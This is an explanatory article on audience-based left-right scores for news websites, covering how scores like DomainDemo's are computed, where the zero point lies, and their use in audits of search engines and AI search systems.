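# Audience-based political leaning scores for news domains: methods, validity and limits

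## What is an audience-based leaning score?

An audience-based leaning score is a number that places a news website on a left-right scale based on the politics of the people who share, follow or read it. A site that Democrats share much more than Republicans do gets a left-leaning score, whatever its articles contain. Researchers have computed these scores since the early 2010s, mostly for American outlets and often from social-media data. They use the scores to describe what people read online, what search engines return and, more recently, which outlets AI systems cite.

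Each score applies to a whole domain, the registered web address used to represent an outlet. A court report, a recipe and an opinion column at nytimes.com all count toward the same score.

### Four meanings of "left-leaning"

CNN, the American cable news network, is a useful test case, because different methods put it in quite different places.

If "left-leaning" describes what CNN publishes, including its wording, choice of stories and opinions, it refers to content slant. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) recruited 749 online workers to rate how favourably political articles treated Democrats and, separately, Republicans. The 10,502 articles were published by 15 American outlets in 2013. The researchers averaged the ratings on a scale from -1 (left) to +1 (right), and their main results use only the workers who did not see the outlet's name. CNN ranked seventh from the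 left, between BBC News and Yahoo News. Its score was close to neutral, since even the New York Times, the leftmost of the mainstream outlets, scored only -0.05.

Professional raters put CNN further left. A rater-based label is a category, such as "lean left", that an organisation or panel gives an outlet after assessing the outlet itself. AllSides' *CNN Digital* page rates CNN's online news Lean Left as of June 2026, and Ad Fontes Media's *CNN Website Bias and Reliability* page rates it Skews Left, with a score of -6.27 on a scale from -42 to +42. Media Bias Fact Check's *CNN* page, which also covers the television channel, gives Left-Center. These labels change over time. AllSides rated CNN Center until 2018, then Lean Left, then Left from January 2021, and returned it to Lean Left in March 2023. Media Bias Fact Check's *What is CNN's Bias and Reliability* (2022) rated the network left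 rather than Left-Center.

For *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), YouGov asked 2,102 American adult citizens whether each of 21 outlets was liberal, moderate, conservative or non-political. It then subtracted the share who called an outlet liberal from the share who called it conservative. CNN, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and the New York Times had the most liberal net scores. Respondents could rate an outlet without being part of its audience.

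The scores measure the political make-up of a domain's audience. For *DomainDemo* (2025), Yang, Goel and colleagues matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to a voter file, a commercial database of registered American voters, and recorded which domains those people shared between 2011 and 2022. On their scale, -1 means that only Democrats share a domain and +1 means that only Republicans do. The score for cnn.com is -0.132, which means that Democrats in the group were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to have shared a CNN link at least once.

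Whether -0.132 makes CNN "left-leaning" depends on the cut-off, the score at which a domain stops counting as centre. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) applies cut-offs of -0.33 and +0.33 to the DomainDemo scores, which makes both cnn.com and nytimes.com centre. Two of the three outlets that Americans most readily call liberal are therefore centrist in a study of whether AI systems favour liberal sources. This doesn't contradict the polls, because "left-leaning" can describe either an outlet's reputation, which the pollsters measured, or the people who share its links, which the DomainDemo scores are based on.

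### What counts as an audience

"Audience" has several meanings too, because people can deal with a news site in several ways and each leaves a different record.

DomainDemo is based on sharing. An account shares a domain when it posts a link to it, or when it retweets or quotes a post that contains one. A Republican who posts a CNN article to mock it counts the same as one who recommends it. Platforms log sharing at enormous scale, but it is an unusual measure of readership. In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) point out that sharing is more public than reading and that people use it to signal who they are. They also note that a small number of accounts do the vast majority of the sharing, and that the people behind those accounts are more partisan than users who do not post about politics.

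Following an outlet's account means signing up to receive its posts, which takes little effort and does not show that the user reads them. A user views a link when it appears on their screen, which depends partly on the platform's ranking algorithm and the user's friends. A click is better evidence of interest. Budak and colleagues used click records from people who had installed the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer, to find out which articles were popular. Browsing records include what people read in private, but only for people who have the software.

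Researchers can also ask people where they get their news. For *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 9,482 American adults in March 2025 about 30 news sources. It found that 48% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans regularly get news from CNN (both figures include independents who lean towards the party). Surveys can include people who never post online, but they rely on respondents’ memory and can only cover a short list of sources.

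In Pew's survey, Democrats are 2.4 times as likely as Republicans to use CNN, compared with 1.3 times in the Twitter data. The two sources differ in several ways. Pew's respondents could have had the television channel in mind, while a domain score covers only the website. Pew sampled all adults in one week of 2025, while DomainDemo covers registered voters on one platform over eleven years. Pew's figure also reflects a habit of getting news from CNN, whereas one link in eleven years is enough for a person to be counted in DomainDemo. An audience-based score describes a particular behaviour in a particular group of people, so interpreting it requires knowing both.

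### Why infer an outlet's politics from its audience?

Finding out what an outlet publishes takes a lot of reading. *Fair and Balanced?* began with about 803,000 articles, and a classifier identified some 115,000 of them as political. The researchers thought even that was too many for human judges, so they used a sample of 10,502 from just 15 outlets. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes the same problem, explaining that researchers developed the traditional methods when they could analyse a small set of publications by hand. DomainDemo, by contrast, has scores for 129,127 domains. When Yang and colleagues looked for rater-based labels to compare with these scores, they found 2,986 domains in common with Media Bias Fact Check and 189 with AllSides.

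Language models are making it cheaper to measure slant from the articles themselves. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to measure the slant of about a million articles, nearly everything that some 100 leading American outlets published online in 2019. Cost is therefore no longer much of a reason to use audience data for large outlets, though it still is for the many thousands of smaller sites.

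With audience data, researchers can also score a domain without choosing people to rate its content. In April 2024 AllSides showed CNN's material, without the branding, to 426 people. Those who placed themselves in the centre or on the right rated it Lean Left on average, and those on the left rated it Center. When ratings depend on the rater's politics, a count of Democrats and Republicans seems more neutral. This advantage is easy to overstate, because raters do not always split this way. In the study by Budak and colleagues, the workers' ratings were uncorrelated with their own party. Researchers who use audience data also still have to decide whose behaviour to count.

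Audience-based scoring assumes that people tend to choose outlets whose politics are close to their own, so an outlet's politics can be inferred from its audience's. The best-known test of this assumption comes from newspapers.

### The evidence from American newspapers

*What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measures the slant of a newspaper's content by comparing its language with that of politicians, so the measure does not rely on anyone's opinion of the newspaper. In the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debates in the US Congress, Republicans used the phrase "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times for the same federal tax on inheritances. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. A newspaper's choice between the two phrases is therefore a small clue to its slant. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as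 "death tax" that year, compared with 1.3 times as often in the more conservative *Washington Times*.

For the full method, Gentzkow and Shapiro discarded phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers to be informative, then kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases whose use differed most clearly between the parties. For each phrase, they estimated how its frequency in a politician's speech changed with George W. Bush's 2004 vote share in that politician's district or state. They then used these estimates to work out, from how often a newspaper used each phrase, how Republican its district would be if the paper were a member of Congress. They did this for 433 daily papers, which together had 74% of American daily circulation. They excluded Associated Press stories and, where possible, opinion pieces, so the index describes the papers' own news reporting.

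Readers preferred papers whose slant matched their own politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro examined circulation by zip code for 290 of the papers, using political donations to estimate each zip code's politics. Papers with a more right-wing slant sold relatively better in more Republican zip codes, even within the same metropolitan area. This gave papers a financial incentive to match their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated, though imprecisely, that an average paper would lose about 18% of its circulation if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant.

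The more heavily a newspaper's home market had voted for Bush, the more Republican its language was. These differences between markets accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in measured slant. Differences between owners accounted for about 4%, which the authors could not distinguish from zero. To test whether conservative papers were instead making their towns conservative, the authors predicted each market's politics from its rate of church attendance in earlier decades, which local papers are unlikely to have affected, and got nearly the same result.

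The 20% figure may understate how much of the variation among newspapers is explained by readers' politics, because the phrase index is noisy. When the index was tested on members of Congress, whose politics are known, its correlation with their politics was only 0.61. Gentzkow and Shapiro infer from this that about 63% of the variation among newspapers is probably noise. If so, and if the noise is unrelated to local politics, readers' politics would account for about half of the real variation. The index also had a modest correlation, 0.40, with readers' ratings of newspapers on a media directory website, though most papers had only a few ratings and the ratings covered opinion pages as well as news.

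This is decent support for using an audience as a proxy for content. Readers sort themselves by slant and publishers cater to the readers they have, so an audience's leaning and an outlet's content should correspond across a large number of outlets. They will not correspond for every outlet, since even on the generous reading half of the real variation has some other source. The study also covers local printed newspapers in 2005, most of which had no competitor in their own city. Its market analysis had to exclude four newspapers with essentially no local market, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. Those four are much closer to the outlets people now argue about.

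### Where audience and content part ways

Budak and colleagues identify a more basic limit. Audience-based methods give "only relative, not absolute, measures of slant", because a small difference in content can be enough to split an audience along party lines. In their article ratings, the two mainstream outlets furthest apart were the New York Times at -0.05 and Fox News at +0.11, a gap of 0.16, or about a third of the distance between "neutral" and "somewhat positive" on the scale the workers used. Yet in Pew's survey 57% of Republicans and 18% of Democrats regularly got news from Fox. The survey and the article ratings are twelve years apart, and a judge who reads one article at a time may miss a slant that builds up over weeks. Even so, the audience figures could not have been used to work out how much the outlets' content differed.

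An audience can also lean for reasons that have little to do with politics. The site of News 9, a local outlet in Oklahoma City, has a DomainDemo score of 0.297, and wickedlocal.com, a local news site in the Boston area, has a score of -0.387. The people who share local news mostly live nearby, and Oklahoma votes Republican while Massachusetts votes Democratic. Some of the difference may be slant, given what Gentzkow and Shapiro found about local papers. But geography alone could explain much of why wickedlocal.com scores well to the left of CNN and falls on the left-leaning side of Yang's cut-off. DomainDemo also includes scores for shopping sites and government pages, for which content slant is hard to define. Yang and colleagues say that their scores do not evaluate content, and Shearer and colleagues give the same warning about Pew's ranking of audiences.

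### Who uses the scores

Researchers who study exposure to political news have used audience-based leaning scores the most, particularly to find out whether people online see mainly news from their own side. To answer that for millions of page visits or shared links, they need a score for the political leaning of every outlet involved. Green and colleagues observe that nearly all studies in this field score the domain rather than the individual story.

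Auditors of search engines adopted the method next. Ronald Robertson and colleagues, for example, published an audit of "partisan audience bias" in Google Search in 2018. Since 2025, researchers have also used the scores in audits of AI search systems, which are language models that search the web and cite pages in their answers. In a source audit, researchers ask such a system questions, or collect questions that users have asked it, then record the outlets it cites and describe them by leaning or quality.

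The scores appeal to people doing this work because of their wide coverage, as Yang's audit shows. It examined more than 366,000 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, which pointed to 1,795 different news domains. DomainDemo had leaning scores for 1,646 of these domains, which accounted for 98.6% of the news citations. The source-quality ratings Yang also used, which combine assessments from several rating organisations and fact-checkers, covered 80.8% of the news citations.

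Auditors outside the United States have had less audience data to work with. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an audit of an Icelandic service, took its audience data from a national survey by the country's Media Commission. The survey covered eleven outlets, and the system cited nine of them, which left 153 references to analyse. The paper calls the result exploratory and notes that it describes each outlet's audience, not the slant of any article the system cited.

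## How is a score computed, and what does zero mean?

DomainDemo, the dataset that gives CNN a score of -0.132, is a good example of how an audience-based score is computed, because Yang and colleagues describe each step. The formula is short, and researchers make most of the decisions that shape a score before applying it, when they choose whose links to count, how to tell which party those people support, and what to treat as sharing.

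### Finding voters on Twitter

Twitter accounts carry no party label, so the researchers looked for their owners in a voter file. In a random 10% sample of all tweets, they found 290 million accounts that had posted between January 2014 and March 2017. They took each user's name from the handle or display name, and the location from the profile. They compared both with October 2017 records for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from TargetSmart, a company that supplies American voter data.

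A shared name is weak evidence that a Twitter account belongs to a particular voter, so the matching rule is strict. The researchers discarded any voter's full name that matched ten or more Twitter accounts. For the rest, they accepted a match only if just one person had that name in the city or state, both on Twitter and in the voter file. A woman with a rare surname who gives her location as Tulsa therefore has a good chance of entering the dataset, while James Smith of Chicago, or anyone who tweets under a pseudonym, has almost no chance. The rule also excludes many bots and organisations, which seldom have the full name and home town of a registered voter.

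Just over 1.5 million accounts passed, about one in 190 of the original sample. They make up the panel, the fixed group of people whose sharing the researchers recorded. Green and colleagues, who use a version of the same panel, describe it as slightly whiter and more female than American Twitter users in general.

### Who counts as a Democrat

American voter files show whether a person voted in a given election and, in states where voters can register by party, the party they registered with, according to a Pew Research Center study of the files. They don't show which candidate or party anyone voted for. TargetSmart's data has no party registration for 20 states, among them Texas, Georgia, Michigan and Virginia. If Yang and colleagues had relied on registration alone, they would have lost the 42.7% of their panel who live in those states.

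They therefore use inferred party as their main measure. TargetSmart estimates the probability that each person votes Democratic, using party registration where it exists along with other indicators. Yang and colleagues use TargetSmart's recommended thresholds, counting people as Republicans if that probability is below 0.35, as Democrats if it is above 0.65, and as independents if it falls in between. An "independent" is therefore someone whose party the model could not predict with much confidence, and who may or may not hold moderate views.

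Inferred party agrees with registered party 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because registration is one of the model's inputs. It is also little evidence of accuracy in the 20 states without party registration, where the model has only the other indicators. Green and colleagues provide some separate evidence, noting that TargetSmart's estimates correlate well with election results in the aggregate. Yang and colleagues also compute a version of the score from registration alone, so a researcher who distrusts the model can check whether a domain's position depends on it.

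The voter file dates from October 2017, while the posts run from May 2011 to April 2022, so someone who changed parties in 2020 appears under their earlier party.

### From links to domains

Over those 132 months, the researchers collected the links that panel members posted, expanded shortened addresses where they could, and reduced each link to its domain. They included links in quote tweets, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's post. Green and colleagues excluded quote tweets because earlier research had found that people who share a link to attack it mostly use quote tweets, so DomainDemo probably contains somewhat more hostile sharing.

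Yang and colleagues kept only domains that at least 50 different panel members had shared, partly to reduce noise and partly to make it harder to identify individuals. The best-known earlier scores, from *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), are based on what registered Democrats and Republicans shared and use a looser threshold. They exclude domains with fewer than 50 total shares, a number that one persistent user could reach alone.

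### The formula

The calculation compares two rates. The Republican sharing rate is the number of Republicans in the panel who shared the domain at least once, divided by the number of Republicans who shared any domain at all. The Democratic sharing rate is the same fraction for Democrats. The score is the difference between the rates divided by their sum:

Score = (Republican rate - Democratic rate) ÷ (Republican rate + Democratic rate)

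Equal rates give a score of zero, and the score reaches -1 or +1 only when one of the rates is zero.

Imagine a panel of 600,000 Democrats and 400,000 Republicans, all of whom have shared something. If 6,000 of the Democrats and 2,000 of the Republicans have shared a domain, its Democratic rate is 1% and its Republican rate is 0.5%. The score is (0.5 - 1) ÷ (0.5 + 1), or -0.33. Using raw head counts instead would give (2,000 - 6,000) ÷ (2,000 + 6,000), or -0.5. The raw figure is further left because the panel contains more Democrats than Republicans.

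Dividing by the size of each party removes that effect. If the panel had twice as many Democrats and they behaved the same way, 12,000 of them would have shared the domain. The raw figure would move to -0.71, but the score would stay at -0.33. The party totals in these fractions are the baseline, the make-up of the whole panel against which the formula compares one domain's audience.

Scores for the smallest domains are unreliable. In the same imaginary panel, a domain with 30 Democratic and 20 Republican sharers scores zero, but one with 25 of each scores +0.20, and a difference of five people can easily arise by chance. Some domains will have even fewer partisan sharers, because independents count towards the minimum of 50. For a national news outlet with many thousands of sharers, the effect of chance is negligible compared with that of the choices that follow.

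### Counting people instead of posts

Someone who has shared a domain once affects its score as much as someone who shares it every morning. The reason to count people rather than posts is that a few accounts do most of the posting. Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 Republicans in the example had each posted the domain 500 times, while everyone else had posted it once. Republicans would have posted 11,980 links and Democrats 6,000. That is about three links for every hundred Republicans in the panel and one for every hundred Democrats, so those 20 people would have moved a score based on posts to the other side of the scale, at +0.50.

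Green and colleagues count every share to keep information about people who share the same content repeatedly. This is reasonable for a study of what circulates on a platform, where a link that one person posts 500 times appears 500 times. A count of people better describes who makes up an outlet's audience.

However, counting each person only once per site can pull scores toward zero, mainly for large outlets. Suppose that over eleven years Democrats post an average of 1.5 links each to a very popular site and Republicans post 0.5, so Democrats share it three times as much by volume. If the links are spread randomly within each party, about 78% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans will have shared the site at least once. The ratio falls from three to about two, and the score moves from -0.50 to -0.33. For a site with a hundredth of the traffic, hardly anyone shares more than one link, so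 the ratio stays close to three and the score close to -0.50.

Real sharing is far less even than this, so the figures are only illustrative. But it is clear that the more people have ever shared an outlet, the more counting people pulls its score towards zero. This may partly explain why cnn.com and nytimes.com are so close to the middle of the scale. Checking this would require the number of people and posts behind each score. Yang and colleagues publish the scores but, for privacy reasons, release those counts only to researchers who apply for them.

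### Leaving out independents

The formula leaves out independents. If 50,000 independents had also shared the domain in the example, it would still score -0.33. This makes sense because the two ends of the scale are parties, and independents belong at neither. Counting them as zeros in the average would pull every score towards the middle, especially for domains whose sharers were difficult for the model to classify.

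The drawback is a sharp boundary. A person with a 64% probability of voting Democratic has no effect on any score, while a person with 66% counts as much as one with 99%. Green and colleagues avoid this by giving each user a position between -1 and +1 based on TargetSmart's probability, so someone with a 90% chance of being a Democrat counts as -0.8. A domain's score is then the average position of the people who shared it, weighted by how often they did. This method uses more of the information in the voter file, but its scores are harder to explain than DomainDemo's, which reflect how likely each party's members are to share a site.

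### Turning scores into ratios

Dividing one plus the score's absolute value by one minus that value gives how many times as likely one party's members are to have shared the domain as the other's. For CNN, Democrats are about 1.3 times (1.132 ÷ 0.868) as likely as Republicans to have shared it.

| Score (either side of zero) | Ratio of the parties' sharing rates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 |
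| 0.132 (CNN) | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.33 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 to 1 |

The same step on the scale can change the ratio by different amounts. Moving from 0 to 0.1 takes a domain from no partisan gap to a slight one, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles a gap that is already very large.

The ratios also make cut-offs easier to judge. Yang's audit of AI search systems uses cut-offs of -0.33 and +0.33, which divide the scale into three equal parts. A domain therefore counts as left-leaning or right-leaning once one party's members are about twice as likely to share it as the other's. Republicans are 1.8 times as likely as Democrats to share News 9 in Oklahoma City, so it remains in the centre, while Democrats are 2.3 times as likely as Republicans to share wickedlocal.com, so it counts as left-leaning.

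For outlets like these, DomainDemo also has a useful measure called localness, which is how far the distribution of a domain's sharers across the states differs from that of the whole panel. Localness is zero if the two distributions are the same and rises as the sharers become more concentrated. If all of a site's sharers lived in a state that was home to 2% of the panel, its localness would be about 5.6. When localness is high, a site's partisan score may mostly reflect where its readers live.

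A two-to-one cut-off is defensible, but so are others. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2020) sorted Twitter accounts into five groups by the average score of the links they shared, and their centre group ran only from -0.1 to +0.1. The same range for DomainDemo's domains would end the centre at a ratio of about 1.2 to 1 and put CNN on the left. The sharing data cannot show which range is right, because researchers have to define how lopsided an audience must be before its outlet "leans".

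### Why zero is not neutral

A score of zero, the midpoint between the cut-offs of -0.33 and +0.33, means only that Democrats and Republicans in the panel were equally likely to have shared a domain. Green and colleagues point out that such a score does not make the domain neutral in any deeper sense.

They give the example of a self-sustaining reputation. If Republicans avoid the New York Times because they regard it as left-leaning, its audience will lean left whatever the newspaper prints, and so will its score. If a newspaper changed its coverage to win them back, its score might not change for years. Zero also depends on the two parties being compared. If Republicans as a group lost interest in mainstream news and shared less of it, every mainstream outlet would move left on the scale even if its coverage stayed the same.

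Zero is also not the score of a typical domain, because the baseline adjusts for how many people each party has in the panel but not for how many different domains those people share. On average, Democrats in the panel shared 74.9 different domains and Republicans 54.5. If a domain had no partisan appeal, so that members of each party shared it as often as they share the average domain, Democrats would be 74.9 ÷ 54.5, or about 1.37, times as likely as Republicans to have shared it. Its score would be (54.5 - 74.9) ÷ (54.5 + 74.9), or about -0.16.

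CNN's score of -0.132 is slightly to the right of that point. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to share CNN, but by a little less than they are for the average domain. (The -0.16 is an original calculation from the averages in DomainDemo, not a figure that Yang and colleagues report.)

If -0.16 is the middle, cut-offs at equal distances from zero are easier to reach on the left than on the right. By the same arithmetic, a domain counts as left-leaning if its ratio of Democratic to Republican sharing is 1.4 times the average domain's, but to count as right-leaning, its ratio of Republican to Democratic sharing has to be 2.7 times the average. Some outlets will therefore fall on the left partly because Democrats in the panel share more overall.

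The true centre may not be -0.16, because the average covers all kinds of domains, including shops, video sites and government pages, and an average for news sites alone might be different. If Democrats share more domains simply because they are more active on Twitter, it makes sense to correct for the extra sharing, since it has nothing to do with any outlet's politics. But if they share more because Twitter circulates many sites that appeal to Democrats in particular, the correction would hide a real difference. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

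Green and colleagues do not adjust their scores for the number of Democrats in the panel, so the middle is not zero. Shares of political links in their Twitter data have an average score of -0.39. The Wall Street Journal scores -0.34, slightly to the right of that average, though anyone who took zero as the middle would call its audience left-leaning.

The New York Times scores -0.59 on Green and colleagues' scale, but DomainDemo, which uses largely the same people, puts it in Yang's centre category. The missing baseline is only one possible reason for the difference. Green and colleagues also counted repeated shares, used probabilities instead of party categories, and analysed only political links from 2017 and 2018. A reader who saw only the two scores could easily conclude that the newspaper's audience had changed.

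### Moving the zero

The formula does not define a neutral point, so some researchers choose an outlet that people already regard as centrist and shift the scale so that this outlet scores zero. Chen and colleagues did this in an experiment on political bias in Twitter's news feed. In July 2019 they released 15 automated accounts, each initially following one of five news sources, from *The Nation* on the left to Breitbart News on the right. All 15 behaved according to the same random rules. Over the next five months, the researchers tracked the political leaning of what the accounts saw and posted.

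Chen and colleagues scored the links using earlier audience-based scores from Robertson and colleagues, which covered about 19,000 news sources. They then averaged the scores of the links in the 200 most recent tweets from USA Today's account in early June. The average was +0.058, slightly towards the Republican side. They subtracted this from every tweet's score, so a raw score of +0.058 became zero and anything lower became left-leaning.

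They did the same for a separate scale based on hashtags. A language-processing method placed each hashtag on a line between #voteblue and #votered according to the other hashtags it tended to appear with. The same 200 tweets from USA Today had a raw score of -0.246 on this scale, which put the account well to the left, whereas the other scale put it slightly to the right. Before the adjustment, zero meant a different political position on each scale, so a reader could not have compared the results.

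Recalibration solves that problem by assuming that USA Today is in the centre. Chen and colleagues based this on AllSides, whose ratings listed USA Today as Center. Recalibration therefore loses some of the independence from raters that makes audience data attractive. AllSides also listed the Associated Press, Reuters, BBC News, NPR News, The Hill and Axios as Center. Their audiences may differ from USA Today's and from one another's, so each outlet could produce a different zero. Averaging several outlets would make the zero less sensitive to one outlet's followers, but it would still depend on the rater's idea of the centre.

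The method also assumes that a centrist outlet has a politically balanced audience. If its subject matter, home city or reputation attracts more readers from one party, setting its score to zero builds that imbalance into the scale.

Subtraction is also a crude correction. It moves every score by the same amount, but near the ends of the scale a small change in score is a large change in the ratio. It can even produce impossible values, such as moving a link that only Democrats share from -1 to -1.058. This hardly matters for outlets near the middle, where most disputes about leaning arise.

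The choice of zero matters much more. Using USA Today's raw score as the middle would place it slightly to the right of zero, while using the average domain in DomainDemo would place it at -0.16. If both applied to the same scale, CNN would score -0.19 with the USA Today adjustment and +0.03 with the DomainDemo one. The comparison is rough because the USA Today figure comes from the older scores, and both the panel and the years differ. Still, the gap of about 0.2 between these two reasonable zeros is larger than the 0.11 between Breitbart and *National Review* on the scale used by Green and colleagues.

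Some findings do not depend on where zero is. To test the news feed for bias, Chen and colleagues compared the average score of the tweets in an automated account's feed with the average score of everything posted by the accounts it followed. They had subtracted the same 0.058 from both averages, so the choice of zero did not affect the difference between them or the conclusion that the feed had no strong or consistent political bias. The choice of zero does affect their finding that accounts which started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, because the researchers had to decide where that side begins.

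Likewise, when audience-based scores are averaged, shifting zero cannot change which of two sets of links is further left, but it can change whether either set counts as left-leaning. If outlets are sorted into categories instead, shifting zero can also affect the comparison, because it moves some outlets across a cut-off. A set of links that relies heavily on those outlets can gain or lose much of its "left-leaning" share while another set barely changes.

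## How else can an audience's politics be measured?

The scores described so far depend on a voter file, which limits them to registered American voters who use their own names online. Researchers can also measure an audience's politics using what people say about themselves, a platform's own records or patterns in what people share. These methods set the zero point differently and are prone to different errors, so an outlet's score can change with the method even if its audience stays the same.

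### What people say about themselves

Some Facebook users state their political views on their profiles. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used these statements to score news stories by the politics of the users who shared them. All three authors worked for Facebook, which gave them access to data that outside researchers could not get.

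The researchers studied 10.1 million active American users who had stated an ideology, and about 7 million links that Americans shared between July 2014 and January 2015. A classifier labelled about 13% of the links as "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and the rest as "soft" content, such as sport and entertainment. They kept the 226,000 hard stories that at least 20 people with a stated ideology had shared.

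Bakshy, Adamic and Messing defined a story's alignment as the average ideology of the Facebook users who shared it. They coded ideology from -2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), as they explain in a companion article, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015). If three liberals, one moderate and one conservative share a story, its alignment is (-1 - 1 - 1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 5, or -0.4. A site's score is the average alignment of its stories. Fox News scored +0.80 and the Huffington Post -0.65. They released data for the 500 most shared sites.

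Because the site score is an average of stories, a story that 50 people shared counts as much as one that 5,000 people shared. Suppose a site has nine stories with evenly balanced audiences of 50 people each, and one story that 5,000 people shared, all of them conservatives. The average across stories is +0.10, while the average across all sharers is +0.92. The first figure better describes the site's usual output, and the second better describes the people who spread its links.

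The Facebook scale's restriction to hard news is an advantage over DomainDemo, which counts every link to a domain. A newspaper's football coverage cannot affect its Facebook score unless the classifier mislabels it as politics.

The main weakness is that people chose whether to state an ideology. Only 9% of American Facebook users did so, according to the companion article. *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), by the same team, puts the figure at 25% of active American adults on the site. Among them, 30.6% of men and 21.9% of women stated an ideology, and people who logged in more often were more likely to do so. The researchers thought it plausible that people who stated an ideology were also more interested in politics. If so, the scores describe what Facebook's more committed partisans share.

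Bakshy and colleagues' scores are averages over the people who shared a site, but later papers often misdescribe them. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2018), in *Political Discourse on Social Media*, describe them as the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a site's Facebook visitors who call themselves conservative. Brown and Gupta (2023), in *Supplementary Materials*, refer to an outlet's "online consumers", although the scores are based on sharing rather than visiting. Reading the average as a fraction can be very misleading. If only moderates share a site, it scores zero, which becomes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who took that for a fraction would conclude that half the audience was conservative, when none of it was.

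### Party registration and support for candidates

Robertson and colleagues used party registration instead of stated ideology for their 2018 audit of Google Search. They matched Twitter accounts to voter records and used the matched panel to score about 19,000 domains. The panel had around 500,000 users, according to Media Cloud's *3 Approaches to Quantifying US Partisanship in News Sources*, and was smaller than the one Yang and colleagues later built the same way for DomainDemo.

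The Robertson formula has the same form as DomainDemo's, applied to registered Republicans and Democrats. Unlike a plain average, it adjusts for the size of each party in the panel. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023), a study of news sharing on Twitter in eight countries, is therefore only approximately right when it groups the Robertson scores with the Facebook ones as averages of the sharers' leanings.

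To audit Google's search results, Robertson and colleagues recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The participants installed a browser extension that collected the pages Google showed them. The researchers then scored the domains on each page and found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which a search engine shows people results that suit their politics.

The researchers found that results near the bottom of the page were more left-leaning than results near the top. Giving more weight to higher positions therefore moved the average page to the right of its unweighted average. For example, if three results score +0.2, 0 and -0.2 from top to bottom, their plain average is zero. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the average is (0.6 + 0 - 0.2) ÷ 6, or about +0.07. This shift does not depend on where zero is set, and it does not mean that Google's results were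 right-leaning overall. The lean varied with the search query and the type of result.

Party registration is an official record, so it is more trustworthy than a guess about someone's politics. But scores based on registration alone leave out people in states such as Texas and Georgia, where voters don't register by party. This matters most for regional outlets. A Texas newspaper's score, for example, would be based only on the people outside Texas who shared it.

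Researchers can also use public support for a candidate, which they can observe without voter records. According to Stanford News, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center labelled some 44,000 Twitter users as probably liberal or conservative, based on which of the two main presidential candidates they retweeted in 2016. The researchers then scored news sources by which group shared them. Media Cloud also has a version that compares followers of Donald Trump with followers of Hillary Clinton.

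For the 2020 election, the Berkman Klein Center divided users more finely. Its *2020 election study resources data* page describes four groups of 1,000 users, who had retweeted Trump, Joe Biden, Elizabeth Warren or Bernie Sanders at least twice in October 2019. Separate groups let researchers see whether Sanders and Biden supporters share different outlets, which a two-party score would hide.

This method only captures people who retweet candidates, and they are unusually interested in politics. Someone who votes Republican at every election but never posts about it will not appear in the data. Journalists also retweet candidates they do not support, to report what they said. Requiring two retweets excludes some of these journalists, but not those who cover a campaign every day.

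### Facebook's categories for advertisers

A company's own classification of its users can cover many more outlets than a panel that researchers assemble. Media Bias Monitor, which Filipe Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses data from Facebook's tools for advertisers, which sorted an audience into five groups: very liberal, liberal, moderate, conservative and very conservative. *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022) reports that the system covers the Facebook audiences of 20,448 news outlets.

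The calculation multiplies each group's share of the audience by a weight from -2 to +2 and adds the results. Take an outlet whose audience is 30% very liberal, 30% liberal, 20% moderate, 10% conservative and 10% very conservative:

Score = (0.3 × -2) + (0.3 × -1) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = -0.6

The weights put a very liberal person exactly twice as far from the middle as a liberal one, which is a convention rather than a finding. Very different audiences can also get the same score. An outlet whose audience is 60% liberal and 40% moderate scores -0.6 too, though it has no conservatives.

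Like the Facebook sharing scores, these scores have no baseline, so zero may not match the average Facebook user. Yang and Colavizza used them to study the news sources that English Wikipedia cites, found an average of -0.51, and concluded that the citations lean liberal. Without knowing what Facebook users as a whole would score, it is hard to say how much of that average is due to Wikipedia's choices and how much to Facebook's audience for news.

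Outside researchers also cannot check how Facebook decided who was liberal. Another problem is that the data describe audiences on Facebook, while researchers usually want scores for web domains. When Yang and Colavizza looked up nytimes.com, they got several results, none of which matched exactly. They averaged all the results in such cases. They tested this method on 1,113 domains that had an exact match among several results, and the averages had a broadly similar distribution to the exact scores. This is reassuring about totals for Wikipedia, but two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still disagree about individual outlets. One bad match could matter a good deal for a source as widely cited as the New York Times.

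### Counts with noise added

Facebook has also given outside researchers data on shared links, adding random noise to the counts so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person shared a link. In 2023 Cody Buntain and colleagues used such data to recover audience scores for links and domains.

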